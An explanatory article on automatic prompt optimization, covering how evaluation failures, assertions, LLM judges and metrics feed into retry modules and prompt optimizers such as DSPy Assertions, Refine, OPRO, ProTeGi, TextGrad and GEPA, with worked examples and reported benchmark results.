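# Using evaluation failures and grades to revise prompts automatically, and what happens when the metric changes too

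## The loop from a failed check to a revised prompt

Automatic prompt optimization uses software to rewrite the instructions in a language model's prompt. The prompt consists of the instructions and examples that accompany every input of a task. Many developers write prompts by hand, trying a wording, looking at a few outputs and then trying another. In the automatic version, a program runs the prompt on a batch of inputs, scores the outputs and passes the bad ones to a language model, which proposes new instructions. If the new instructions score better, they replace the old ones.

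That procedure depends on the scoring, which people also revise when they find that a check was too strict or missed a fault they care about. Once both the prompt and the check can change, a higher score can come from better outputs or from an easier check, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* shows the procedure on a toy task. DSPy is a framework for building programs out of calls to language models. The tutorial starts with a one-line prompt asking for a classical haiku, and the scoring code counts lines and syllables and penalises adjectives and articles, among other checks. Optimization expanded the prompt into a long list of requirements and raised a small model's score from 78.1% to 90.1%. A much larger model scored 82.4% with the original prompt. These scores don't show whether the haiku became better poems, because the code measured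 only the features it was written to check.

### Prompts, assertions, judges and metrics

Suppose a team wants to pull names out of social media posts with this prompt: "Extract up to three well-known entities from the post and describe each in one sentence." This invented example is based on a prompt for reading tweets in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of how nine developers build checks for model outputs.

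An assertion is a check on one output that returns true or false. "The list has at most three items" is an assertion that a few lines of code can check. "Every item is well known" is harder to write as code, so the team writes a second prompt that asks a language model to check it. A language model prompted to grade outputs is called an LLM judge. An evaluator is whatever does the scoring, whether code, a model or a person, together with the criteria used.

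Each of these graders has tradeoffs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but liable to reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. LLM judges can handle open-ended text, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human grades. Human graders set the standard for both, but they are slow and fairly expensive.

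The metric is the rule that turns the evaluator's verdicts into the number being maximised. DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* gives the usual arithmetic, in which true/false verdicts become a percentage and numerical scores become a mean. When each output faces several checks, the team must also choose how to combine them. Suppose the team tests 20 posts, of which five fail the length check, three fail the "well known" check, and two of those fail both. If a post must pass every check to count, 14 of 20 succeed and the score is 70%. If the metric averages over individual checks, 32 of 40 succeed and the same posts score 80%. An optimizer (the program or model that proposes changes to the prompt and keeps some of them) will behave differently under the two rules, because only the second gives credit for fixing one fault in an output that has two.

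Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the task formally. Leaving the model's weights alone, call the prompt π, the input x, and whatever the evaluator needs to know about that input m (a reference answer, perhaps, or a grading rubric). The system Φ produces the output Φ(x; π), and the metric μ gives it a score between 0 and 1. The optimizer looks for the prompt that maximises the expected score

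E[ μ( Φ(x; π), m ) ]

over all the inputs the task will bring, while spending no more than a set number of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one input, including its scoring. Nobody has all the inputs, of course. Every optimizer works from a sample, and the score it reports is an estimate.

### Once around the loop

For that reason the team sorts its posts into three groups before it starts. The optimizer may study the outputs on the training cases in detail. It uses the validation cases only to compare one prompt with another. The held-out cases it never sees, and the team keeps them for a test at the end. The 20 posts above are the validation cases, so the current prompt stands at 14 out of 20. One round then goes like this:

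1. The optimizer runs the current prompt on the training posts.
2. The evaluator checks each output, and the metric turns the verdicts into a score.
3. The optimizer collects the failures, each with a note on what went wrong. Several notes read "five items, the limit is three".
4. A language model reads the current prompt, the failures and the notes, and proposes an edit: "If the post names more than three entities, keep the three best known." This step is reflection.
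5. The optimizer runs the edited prompt on the validation posts, where 16 of 20 outputs now pass.
6. Since 16 beats 14, the optimizer keeps the edit. Had the score fallen, it would have gone back to the old prompt. Either way it returns to the first step, until the budget runs out.

The notes in the third step are important because a zero alone doesn't show which of several requirements an output broke. In the haiku tutorial, the scoring function therefore returns a sentence with the zero, such as "Don't reference the input season verbatim", which the reflecting model can turn almost directly into an instruction. When people label the data, their remarks can serve the same purpose.

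Real optimizers vary the steps. GEPA, the optimizer used in the tutorial, first tries an edit on a small batch of training cases and runs the validation cases only if the score on that batch improves. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) stays close to the plain version. Its experiments used 100, 200 or 300 examples, split equally between training and validation, ran at most three iterations, and used a separate test set only to score the selected prompt. DSPy's developers suggest using 20% of the examples for training and 80% for validation with prompt optimizers, and note that this is often the reverse of the usual split for training neural networks. They don't explain why in that advice, but a plausible reason is that a model can write a sensible rule after reading a handful of failures, whereas deciding whether the rule helped takes many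 more cases.

Twenty posts are too few for that decision. A prompt that passes 70% of posts in the long run will often pass 12 or 16 of a random 20, so the step from 14 to 16 could be luck. Picking a winner makes the problem worse. If six candidate prompts each have a true pass rate of 70% and their luck is independent, the best of them will score about 82% on average over 20 posts, purely because the optimizer chose it for its high score. Held-out cases guard against this because they played no part in the choice, so the winner's luck on the validation posts does not carry over to them. That protection ends if the team uses the held-out result to choose again.

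### Repairing an output and repairing the prompt

A quicker response to a failed check is to ask again. If the model lists five entities and the length check fails, the program calls the model again, perhaps adding that the list was too long, and the user gets three entities. But the prompt hasn't changed, so the next post with five names will probably fail the same way.

DSPy's *Output Refinement* describes such a module, Refine, which runs a program up to a chosen number of times and stops once an output scores high enough. After each failed attempt except the last, it generates feedback and supplies it as hints for the next attempt. These hints apply only to the current input. Software for the two repairs can look similar because in both, a check fails, a model receives an explanation, and something improves. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) offered both in one system, using the same assertions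 to correct outputs at run time and to build better programs beforehand.

A retry takes extra time and money on every input that fails, for as long as the system runs. Shankar and colleagues point out that an assertion that wrongly fails good outputs will trigger needless reruns and slow the whole system down. A retry also needs a check that works without a reference answer, because live inputs do not come with one. Optimization requires a batch of rollouts only once, and it can use labelled cases.

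A retry affects only one post, but a prompt edit affects every later input, including those the old prompt handled well. The new sentence about keeping "the three best known" might lead the model to pad its list to three when a post mentions only two people. The loop therefore has to test an edit on more than the failures that prompted it. For the same reason, Anthropic's engineers recommend regression tests, which are tasks the system already handles and where the pass rate should stay close to 100%.

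### What may change between rounds

The prompt, the evaluator and the test data can all change between rounds. (The underlying model can change too, but then the team is no longer comparing prompts alone.) The loop is built to change the prompt, and it keeps or discards each edit by comparing two scores. That comparison measures the effect of the edit only if the evaluator and the test data stay the same. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, make the general argument that a comparison between models should define the candidate, which here is the prompt, and fix or match everything outside it.

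In the invented example, dropping the "well known" check raises the original prompt's score from 14 passes to 15, or from 70% to 75%, though no output has changed. Changing a real evaluator can move scores further. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded 800 saved runs from an airline customer service benchmark, without running any model, after the benchmark's maintainers had revised the criteria for 14 of its 50 tasks. 77 verdicts flipped, some in each direction, individual models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. An optimizer that scored its old prompt before such a revision and its new prompt after it could easily keep the worse one.

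A metric can change even when its criteria stay the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced only the judge model with the next version from the same family, keeping the rubric and a pool of research proposals fixed. One family became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. In another, the newer judge wrote a tailored justification for each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang note that a conversion rule can correct the old scores if the new judge only shifts all its scores, but if it ranks outputs in a different order, the old outputs have to be scored again. Teams can make this practical by keeping an anchor set, which is a fixed set of outputs, ideally with human grades, that they score under every version of the metric.

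Sometimes the evaluator should change. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found faults in the evaluation, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the bugs were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive program, it scored 95%. The model was the same throughout, so the higher score doesn't mean it improved. Because the grading and the surrounding program changed together, we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

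Changing the test data raises the same difficulty, even though adding yesterday's failures to the test set is good practice. Lee and Kahng (2025) built a system around this practice in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. They see the fixed test set as a leftover from when changing a model was slow, and think the tests should grow along with the prompt now that a developer can change it in seconds. Suppose the extraction team adds ten awkward posts to its 20. The new prompt passes 16 of the original posts and five of the awkward ones, or 70% of the 30. The old prompt also scored 70%, but on the easier set, so comparing the two scores hides the improvement. The old prompt passes only 16 of all 30 posts, or 53%. The team can add tests and still compare prompts fairly if it reruns the earlier prompt each time the set grows.

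The idea of deliberately changing the prompt and the evaluator together goes back at least to 2024. Shankar and colleagues, whose tool EvalGen helps people build assertions from their grades, ended their paper by noting that users increasingly want their prompts to improve automatically from assertion results. When a group of outputs fails a check, the software should add an instruction that fixes the problem. As future work, they proposed a "co-evolutionary" cycle in which a tool would adjust the assertions based on how the prompt performed, use the results to suggest further prompt edits, and continuously refine both. Their study had already given them a reason to doubt that assertions would stay fixed, since developers changed their criteria as they graded, a tendency the paper named criteria drift. By October 2026, *DUET* (2026) had implemented a version of the idea, with one prompt for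 an agent that carries out tasks, another for the agent that grades it, and an optimizer that rewrites both.

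## Retrying an output that failed a check

The simplest kind of retry has no separate check. A language model criticises its own draft and then rewrites it. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned this into a procedure with one model and three prompts, for drafting, criticising and rewriting:

1. The model receives the drafting prompt and the input x, and writes a first output y₀.
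2. The same model receives x and its latest output yₜ, and writes feedback fbₜ.
3. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the output and goes back to step 2.

When it rewrites, the model M reads the whole history:

yₜ₊₁ = M( p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ )

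Here p_refine is the rewriting prompt and ‖ joins texts. The input includes the earlier drafts and critiques to keep the model from repeating its mistakes.

The critique prompt contains examples of feedback that identifies a specific fault and suggests a remedy. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model's feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the model then used in the rewrite. Generic feedback worked less well. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

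Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's coverage rose from 15% to 45% on a task that asked for text using 20 to 30 given words, while its maths score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critiques explain the difference, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. The maths gain rose above five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed refinements of code and maths, and attributed 94% of them to bad feedback and 6% to a faulty rewrite.

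### Correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how well models revise their answers using only their own judgement. After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on school maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, by 6.5 points in maths. Earlier studies had found gains on the same benchmarks because their programs looked up the right answer to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. The lookup prevented any correct answer from being revised, whereas models relying on their own judgement changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

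Huang and colleagues also retested the task with the 20 to 30 words. The original drafting prompt had not made clear that every word must appear, although the critique prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. They added that requirement to the drafting prompt, and a single call then covered 81.8% of the words, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after seven calls. Running the self-correction step on top of the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%. So at least part of the original gain came from an instruction that was missing from the drafting prompt. A team whose retries keep fixing the same fault should check whether its own prompt omits an instruction that would prevent it.

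Later work explains why the evidence on self-correction is so mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the wrong answers that a revision repairs from the right answers that it spoils. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

When a model revises its answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. In maths, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at only 17.4% and had few right answers to lose. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would lose about 14 points. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

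Whether self-correction helps also depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found significant gains on all their benchmarks when they pooled results from five models, contrary to the blunt conclusion of 2023. The largest gains came on a logic problem called SAT, in which a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% on it without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the same model spoiled slightly more answers than it corrected. The comparison favors self-correction because the baseline had only one attempt. Huang and colleagues had argued that a fair baseline should get as many model calls, for example by taking a majority vote over several fresh answers.

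*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on whether models have trouble finding faults or fixing them. Each of its 1,000 problems comes with a checklist of about ten yes/no items, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5% of the problems at first and 31.3% by the fifth turn. It reached 75.8% when it was shown the full checklist but not told which items it had failed, and 94.7% when the feedback named the failed items. Those last two figures somewhat overstate the model's ability, since most of the checklists came from reference answers and could give away part of the solution. Small models gained much less, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1% with full guidance.

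In another test, the feedback covered half of the checklist. The models fixed the faults it mentioned but still struggled with the rest. These studies don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, whose recovery and harm rates may well be better. Still, a good retry message is likely to help any model that has trouble finding its own faults.

### Assert and Suggest

An outside check can also spare the good outputs. If the check is reliable, the program revises only what failed, and the harm term in Zhang's formula drops out. *DSPy Assertions* (the 2023 system that used the same checks for retries and for optimization) let developers place checks between the steps of a program. The developer writes a condition, can add an error message, and wraps both in either Assert or Suggest. If r is the number of retries so far and R is the limit, three things can happen:

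- The condition is true. The program continues and r returns to zero.
- The condition is false and r is below R. The program enters a retry state, in which it goes back to the model call that produced the output and runs it again, with r one higher.
- The condition is false and r has reached R. Assert stops the program with an error. Suggest logs a warning and lets the program continue with the output that failed.

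R was two by default. In the retry state, the software adds two fields to the prompt for that one call: the failed output and the developer's message about it.

The standard example is a program that answers a question by searching Wikipedia twice, writing a new query each time. A query that is too long tends to retrieve irrelevant passages, and a repeated one retrieves passages the program already has. So the developer adds two Suggest statements, which require each query to be under 100 characters and to differ from earlier ones.

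The documentation for *DSPy Assertions* shows an example of a retry. The question asks for an actress who appeared in the short film *The Shore* and was the youngest ever to play Ophelia for the Royal Shakespeare Company. The model's first query includes all these details and is 114 characters long, so it fails the length check. The program calls the model again with the same question and passages, adding a "Past Query" line that contains the long query and an "Instructions" line that reads "Query should be short and less than 100 characters". The model then writes "actress Ophelia RSC Hamlet" + "actress The Shore", which is 50 characters long. If a query had been too similar to an earlier one, the error message would have listed the earlier queries so that the model could avoid them.

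The new query is shorter, but it isn't a good one. A passage from the first search had already named Kerry Condon as the youngest Ophelia, so the useful next search was for Condon and *The Shore*. Neither check tests whether a query is a useful next step. Similarly, in the full experiment, retries raised the share of checks passed from 66.2% to 88.0%, but the share of correct answers only from 41.6% to 43.0%.

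### How failures get into the lasting prompt

*DSPy Assertions* also used the checks while an optimizer built the prompt. The optimizer runs a "teacher" copy of the program on training inputs, keeps the runs whose final answers score well, and adds them as examples to the prompt of the "student" copy, which is the one used afterward. The teacher and student can use the same model, as they did in the experiments.

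The weakness of this method is that a run can reach the right answer in spite of a bad step. Suppose the teacher writes an overlong query that happens to find the right page. The final answer is correct, so the optimizer keeps the run, and the student gets a bad query to imitate. With assertions switched on, the teacher must retry the query first, and the example that enters the prompt normally contains a short one. (The developers called this a guarantee, but by their own definition a Suggest lets a failing output through once the retries run out.)

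When the teacher writes a bad query, receives the error message and writes a better one, the optimizer can also add all three to the student's prompt as an example. The student may then avoid the mistake on its first attempt, which saves a retry, but the prompt is longer on every call.

### The 2023 experiment

The developers tested all this with GPT-3.5 on four tasks built from HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They used 300 examples for training, 300 for development and 500 for the final test. The tasks were to answer a question briefly, answer a question at length with citations, write the answer choices for a quiz in JSON format, and write a tweet that answers a question. The table gives the test results for the quiz and tweet tasks, in percent.

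| Set-up | Quiz validity | Tweets without hashtags | Engaging tweets | Tweet quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30.5 | 19.8 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| Plain prompt, with retries | 70.5 | 67.6 | 36.4 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary optimization | 81.7 | 100 | 2.0 | 32.8 |
| Optimization with assertions | 80.5 | 95.0 | 73.0 | 42.9 |
| Optimization with assertions, and retries | 87.2 | 96.2 | 85.0 | 45.0 |

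For the quizzes, retries raised the share in correct JSON from 37.6% to 98.8%. Validity, which is zero for a quiz with broken JSON or without the right answer, rose from 30.5% to 70.5%. But ordinary optimization, which showed the model good examples, reached 81.7% validity without assertions or retries. Using assertions during optimization didn't improve on that, but retrying afterward added the last few points. The wording of the instruction also mattered. The plain prompt in the table listed the requirements, and a barer version scored 2.3%.

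The tweets are a harder case because the checks conflicted. A tweet had to contain no hashtags, stay within 280 characters, include the correct answer, be engaging and be faithful to the retrieved passages. Retries tripled the share without hashtags, but the share with the correct answer fell from 46.0% to 41.0%, and overall quality stayed flat. The developers suspected that applying checks one after another can undo earlier fixes. A message that asks for a more captivating tweet doesn't mention hashtags, so the model may well add one. Of two tweets about the Treaty of Trianon, the one without a hashtag failed the engagement check, and the one that passed it ended in "#HistoryUnveiled". Suggest makes such conflicts easy to miss because the program continues with the failing tweet after the last retry.

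One of the checks was also faulty. In the published program, the model that judges faithfulness receives "N/A" instead of the retrieved passages, so its feedback could hardly have made a tweet more faithful.

In the table, the share of engaging tweets falls from 32.2% to 2.0% under ordinary optimization, while overall quality rises slightly. This can happen because a tweet with the right answer and the right length is scored as the average of the five checks, weighted equally. The rise in tweets without hashtags, from 20% to 100%, therefore more than offsets the drop in engaging ones.

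Adding assertions during optimization raised the share of engaging tweets to 73.0%, but the result reversed when the developers repeated the experiment with a barer instruction. In that version, 46.6% of tweets were engaging under ordinary optimization and 2.6% with assertions. A likely explanation is that the model copies the style of the few examples in its prompt, so the result depends heavily on which examples the search picks. The gain in overall quality was steadier, though it shrank from about ten points to under four with the barer instruction. That score is made up of the same checks that triggered the program's retries, and a language model judged two of them. The tasks with reference answers give more independent evidence, and there the effect was mixed. Compared with ordinary optimization, using assertions in both places raised correct short answers from 40.4% to 45.4%, while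 the share of long answers that contained the right fact fell from 56.4% to 55.4%.

### Refine and BestOfN

In version 2.6, DSPy replaced assertions with two modules, BestOfN and Refine, which can wrap one step of a program or the whole program. Both need a reward function, a threshold and a maximum number of attempts N. The reward function takes the input and the output and returns a number. It is similar to a metric, but DSPy uses it to choose between outputs for one input rather than between prompts.

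BestOfN simply tries again. Each attempt samples afresh from the model at temperature 1.0, a setting that makes the outputs vary, and bypasses the stored result of the last call. The module returns the first output whose reward reaches the threshold, or the best of the N if none does. One example in the documentation asks for a summary of about 75 words, with the reward

max( 0, 1 − |words − 75| / 125 )

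and a threshold of 0.9. Any summary of 63 to 87 words is close enough to end the search, which otherwise runs to 50 attempts.

If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N passes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 30% and three attempts, that chance is about 66%. But if the prompt leads the model to write 300 words nearly every time, and that length fails the check, p is close to zero and fresh samples won't help much. The retry prompt then needs to include what was wrong with the failed output.

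Refine gives it that information. DSPy's *Built-in module variants* explains that after a failed attempt, a separate model call reads the program's source code, each step's inputs and outputs, and the reward function's source code. It then writes advice for each step, which the next attempt receives as an extra field in the prompt. With assertions, the only explanation a retry received was the developer's error message, if there was one.

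A single reward also changes how the module handles conflicting checks. If the reward function adds up the scores for all five tweet requirements, the module keeps the tweet with the highest total, so a later attempt that brings back a hashtag can't replace a better earlier one. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each requirement.

Assert stopped the program when the last retry failed, but according to DSPy's published source code, BestOfN returns the best output even if it is below the threshold. A program that moves from Assert to BestOfN must therefore test the result again if it has a strict requirement. Advice based on the reward function's code can also steer the model towards whatever that code measures. Repeated refinement can then raise the score without improving the text, as it did in an experiment on essay editing.

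A weak reward function can also bring back the problem of self-correction. One of DSPy's own examples uses Refine to improve factual accuracy, and its reward comes from a model that sees only the answer and decides whether it is true. Unless the developer uses a different model as the judge or gives it sources to consult, the same model writes and judges the answer without any outside information.

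If Refine produces the same hint, "list at most three entities", for forty posts in a day, that hint probably belongs in the prompt, where reflective rewriting would put it.

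## Turning failures into new instructions

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, a method for improving prompts. The optimizing model sees a list of earlier instructions with their scores, plus a few sample problems, but no failed outputs. It writes new instructions, and a program scores them and adds them to the list. This repeats until the model finds nothing better or reaches a step limit.

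*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reproduces such a list for school maths problems, where each instruction is the opening of an answer. "The answer is" scored 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scored 72, so a model could infer that starting by working through the problem helps. But the list doesn't show which problems were answered incorrectly, or why. OPRO's best instructions still beat human-written ones by up to 8% on the maths benchmark GSM8K.

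In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave the model the failures as well. Their optimizer, ProTeGi, runs the prompt on a batch of examples, shows a model some of the failures, and asks it to describe the flaws in the prompt. The model then edits the prompt to correct them. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) quotes a similar request from another optimizer, PE2: "Give a reason why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong."

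ProTeGi's developers called the written criticism a "textual gradient". When a neural network is trained, the gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce it. The criticism similarly indicates how to change the prompt. ProTeGi makes many edited and paraphrased versions of each prompt, keeps the best few, and repeats the process with those, which is called beam search. According to *Introducing MAPO* (2024), which built on ProTeGi, the usual settings were batches of 64 examples, four criticisms, and six rounds with four surviving prompts in each. The survey *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) reports that ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by up to 31% on tasks such as detecting fake news.

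TextGrad extended the analogy to programs made of several model calls. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks TextGrad down into three requests to a model. Here π is the prompt, y is the output, and L is a text that evaluates the output.

1. How can the output change to improve its evaluation? The reply stands in for the derivative ∂L/∂y.
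2. How can the prompt change so that the output improves in that way? The reply stands in for ∂L/∂π = (∂y/∂π)(∂L/∂y), which is the chain rule of calculus.
3. Update the prompt using this advice. This stands in for the step π′ = π − α ∂L/∂π, although the step size α has no counterpart in text.

In a longer program, TextGrad passes the criticism backward from the final output through each call that contributed to it.

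### How GEPA works

GEPA, the optimizer from the haiku tutorial, also uses written criticism, but it generates the diagnosis and the new prompt together. Agrawal and colleagues designed it for systems with several model calls, or modules, each with its own prompt. The goal is still to maximize the expected score within a budget of rollouts, but GEPA optimizes a list of prompts Π = (π₁, …, πₖ) instead of the single prompt π.

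The developer supplies the system, the training and validation cases, a metric μ, and a feedback function μ_f, which returns text along with the score, as the haiku scorer did. Many metrics already produce such text but discard it. For example, a program that tests code may receive a detailed compiler error and report only a zero, whereas the feedback function keeps the error. For question answering, Agrawal and colleagues' function lists the relevant documents that the search has not yet found. For a task about following precise instructions, it lists which constraints the output met and which it missed.

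In DSPy's version, the function also receives the name of the module that GEPA is about to revise, so it can give feedback on that step alone. If the developer's function returns only a number, DSPy uses "This trajectory got a score of" followed by the number as the feedback.

GEPA starts with a pool that contains only the original system, and scores it on every validation case. Then it repeats these steps:

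1. It draws a candidate from the pool to serve as the parent.
2. It picks one module to revise, taking the modules in turn.
3. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three training cases and records the execution trace, which includes what the module received, what it wrote, and any reasoning on the way.
4. The feedback function scores each run and comments on it.
5. A model reads the module's current prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt. GEPA's request tells it to include "niche and domain specific factual information about the task", and any general strategy that worked.
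6. GEPA runs the changed system on the same three cases. If the average score has not improved, it discards the change. Otherwise the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on all the validation cases.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

In step 1, GEPA can choose a parent that doesn't have the best average score. For each validation case, it finds the candidates with the highest score so far. From these it removes any candidate that another one matches or beats on every case, then picks at random from the rest, weighting each by the number of cases on which it is best or tied for best. The "Pareto" in GEPA's full name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to this remaining set. Suppose prompt A passes 14 of the extraction team's 20 posts and prompt B passes only 12, but B handles two Spanish posts that A gets wrong. B can still be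 chosen, because whatever helps it with Spanish posts may be worth building on.

GEPA can also merge two candidates. Suppose one line of descent has improved the prompt that writes search queries, and another has improved the prompt that summarises the results. If both lines started from the same ancestor and neither candidate scores below it, GEPA copies the ancestor and inserts the improved prompt from each line. If both lines changed the same module, it takes that prompt from the higher-scoring candidate. Merging doesn't require a model to write anything, but it needs at least two modules, so it can't help the extraction team with its single prompt.

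### One iteration on three failed posts

The team's prompt has been edited once and now reads: "Extract up to three well-known entities from the post and describe each in one sentence. If the post names more than three entities, keep the three best known." GEPA draws three training posts (again invented). All three outputs pass the length check and fail the "well known" check. The metric averages the two checks, so each output scores 0.5.

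| Post | Entities in the output | Feedback text |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch at Rosie's with Mum, then the new Dune film | Rosie's, Mum, Dune | Rosie's is a local café and Mum is a private person. Only Dune is well known, so one item was enough. |
| Radiohead on repeat, flat white, rain | Radiohead, flat white, rain | A drink and the weather are not well-known entities. |
| My cousin Dave thinks Messi is overrated | Messi, Dave | Dave is the poster's cousin. A stranger would not recognise the name. |

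The reflecting model can find two causes here. The extraction model seems to treat three as a target, and the prompt never explains what "well known" means. So it writes:

"List at most three well-known entities from the post and describe each in one sentence. An entity is well known if a stranger to the poster would recognise the name. Leave out relatives, friends, local businesses and everyday objects. If more than three qualify, keep the three best known. If fewer qualify, list only those, even if that leaves the list empty."

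GEPA tries this prompt on the same posts. Suppose the outputs for the first and third now pass both checks, while the second still includes the flat white. The average rises from 0.5 to (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.83, so GEPA adds the prompt to the pool.

That is an easy test, because the edit came from the same three posts. A prompt with the added line "Never list Dave" could also have passed. The rule about local businesses may even make the model wrongly leave out a famous restaurant. The team finds out only when GEPA runs the prompt on the 20 validation posts, which might mention a restaurant but are unlikely to mention Dave.

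### Results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, using a small open model, Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. One task was HotpotQA, which the assertions experiment had also used. Among the others, HoVer requires finding the Wikipedia pages needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise constraints on its output. In PUPA, a trusted model has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of maths problems.

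They compared GEPA with two main rivals. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, leaves the prompt unchanged. It runs the system several times on each input and adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring runs more likely. MIPROv2 optimizes prompts, but it writes its candidate instructions and collects sets of worked examples at the start. It then searches for the combination that scores best, using the results so far to decide what to try next. The table gives test scores in percent, without merging.

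| Task | Qwen3 8B, original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, original prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
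| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA scored 6 percentage points above GRPO on average, though GRPO scored higher on AIME. The average depends heavily on HotpotQA, where GEPA led by 19 points. On LiveBench-Math, the two were less than a point apart. Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO only on Qwen3 8B, so these results don't show how reinforcement learning would compare on a stronger model.

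They also report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO ran for 24,000. It counts all of GRPO's rollouts but only those GEPA used to reach its best prompt. GEPA's full budget averaged 3,936 rollouts per task, about a sixth of GRPO's. GEPA used most of those to score candidates on the validation cases, and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts. All its runs on GPT-4.1 Mini together cost $86.

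Part of GEPA's advantage over GRPO may come from the information it received. On HotpotQA, its feedback named the documents that the search should have found, while GRPO learned from the score alone. The experiment suggests that GEPA makes good use of feedback that explains a score, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare if both received only scores.

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA with merging gained 13.3 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2. Without merging, GEPA gained 12.2. On Qwen3 8B, merging lowered GEPA's average gain from 9.6 to 7.2 points, and the IFBench score fell from 38.6% to 28.2%, well below the original prompts' score. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they used the wrong settings for the smaller model and merged at the wrong time. DSPy nevertheless turns merging on by default.

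### The prompts it writes

For HotpotQA, the prompt for writing the second search query began as one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned it into a page of instructions. According to the new prompt, the first search has usually covered one part of the question, and the second should look for what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question. If the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the recommended query is one like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

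Much of this is information about the system that the original prompt left out. That one line gave the model that writes the query little indication that another search had already run, or that repeating the question would return the same pages. This may be why the prompts also work on other models. Prompts that GEPA optimized on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 achieved by optimizing on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. GEPA's prompts are also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, because they contain rules instead of whole worked examples.

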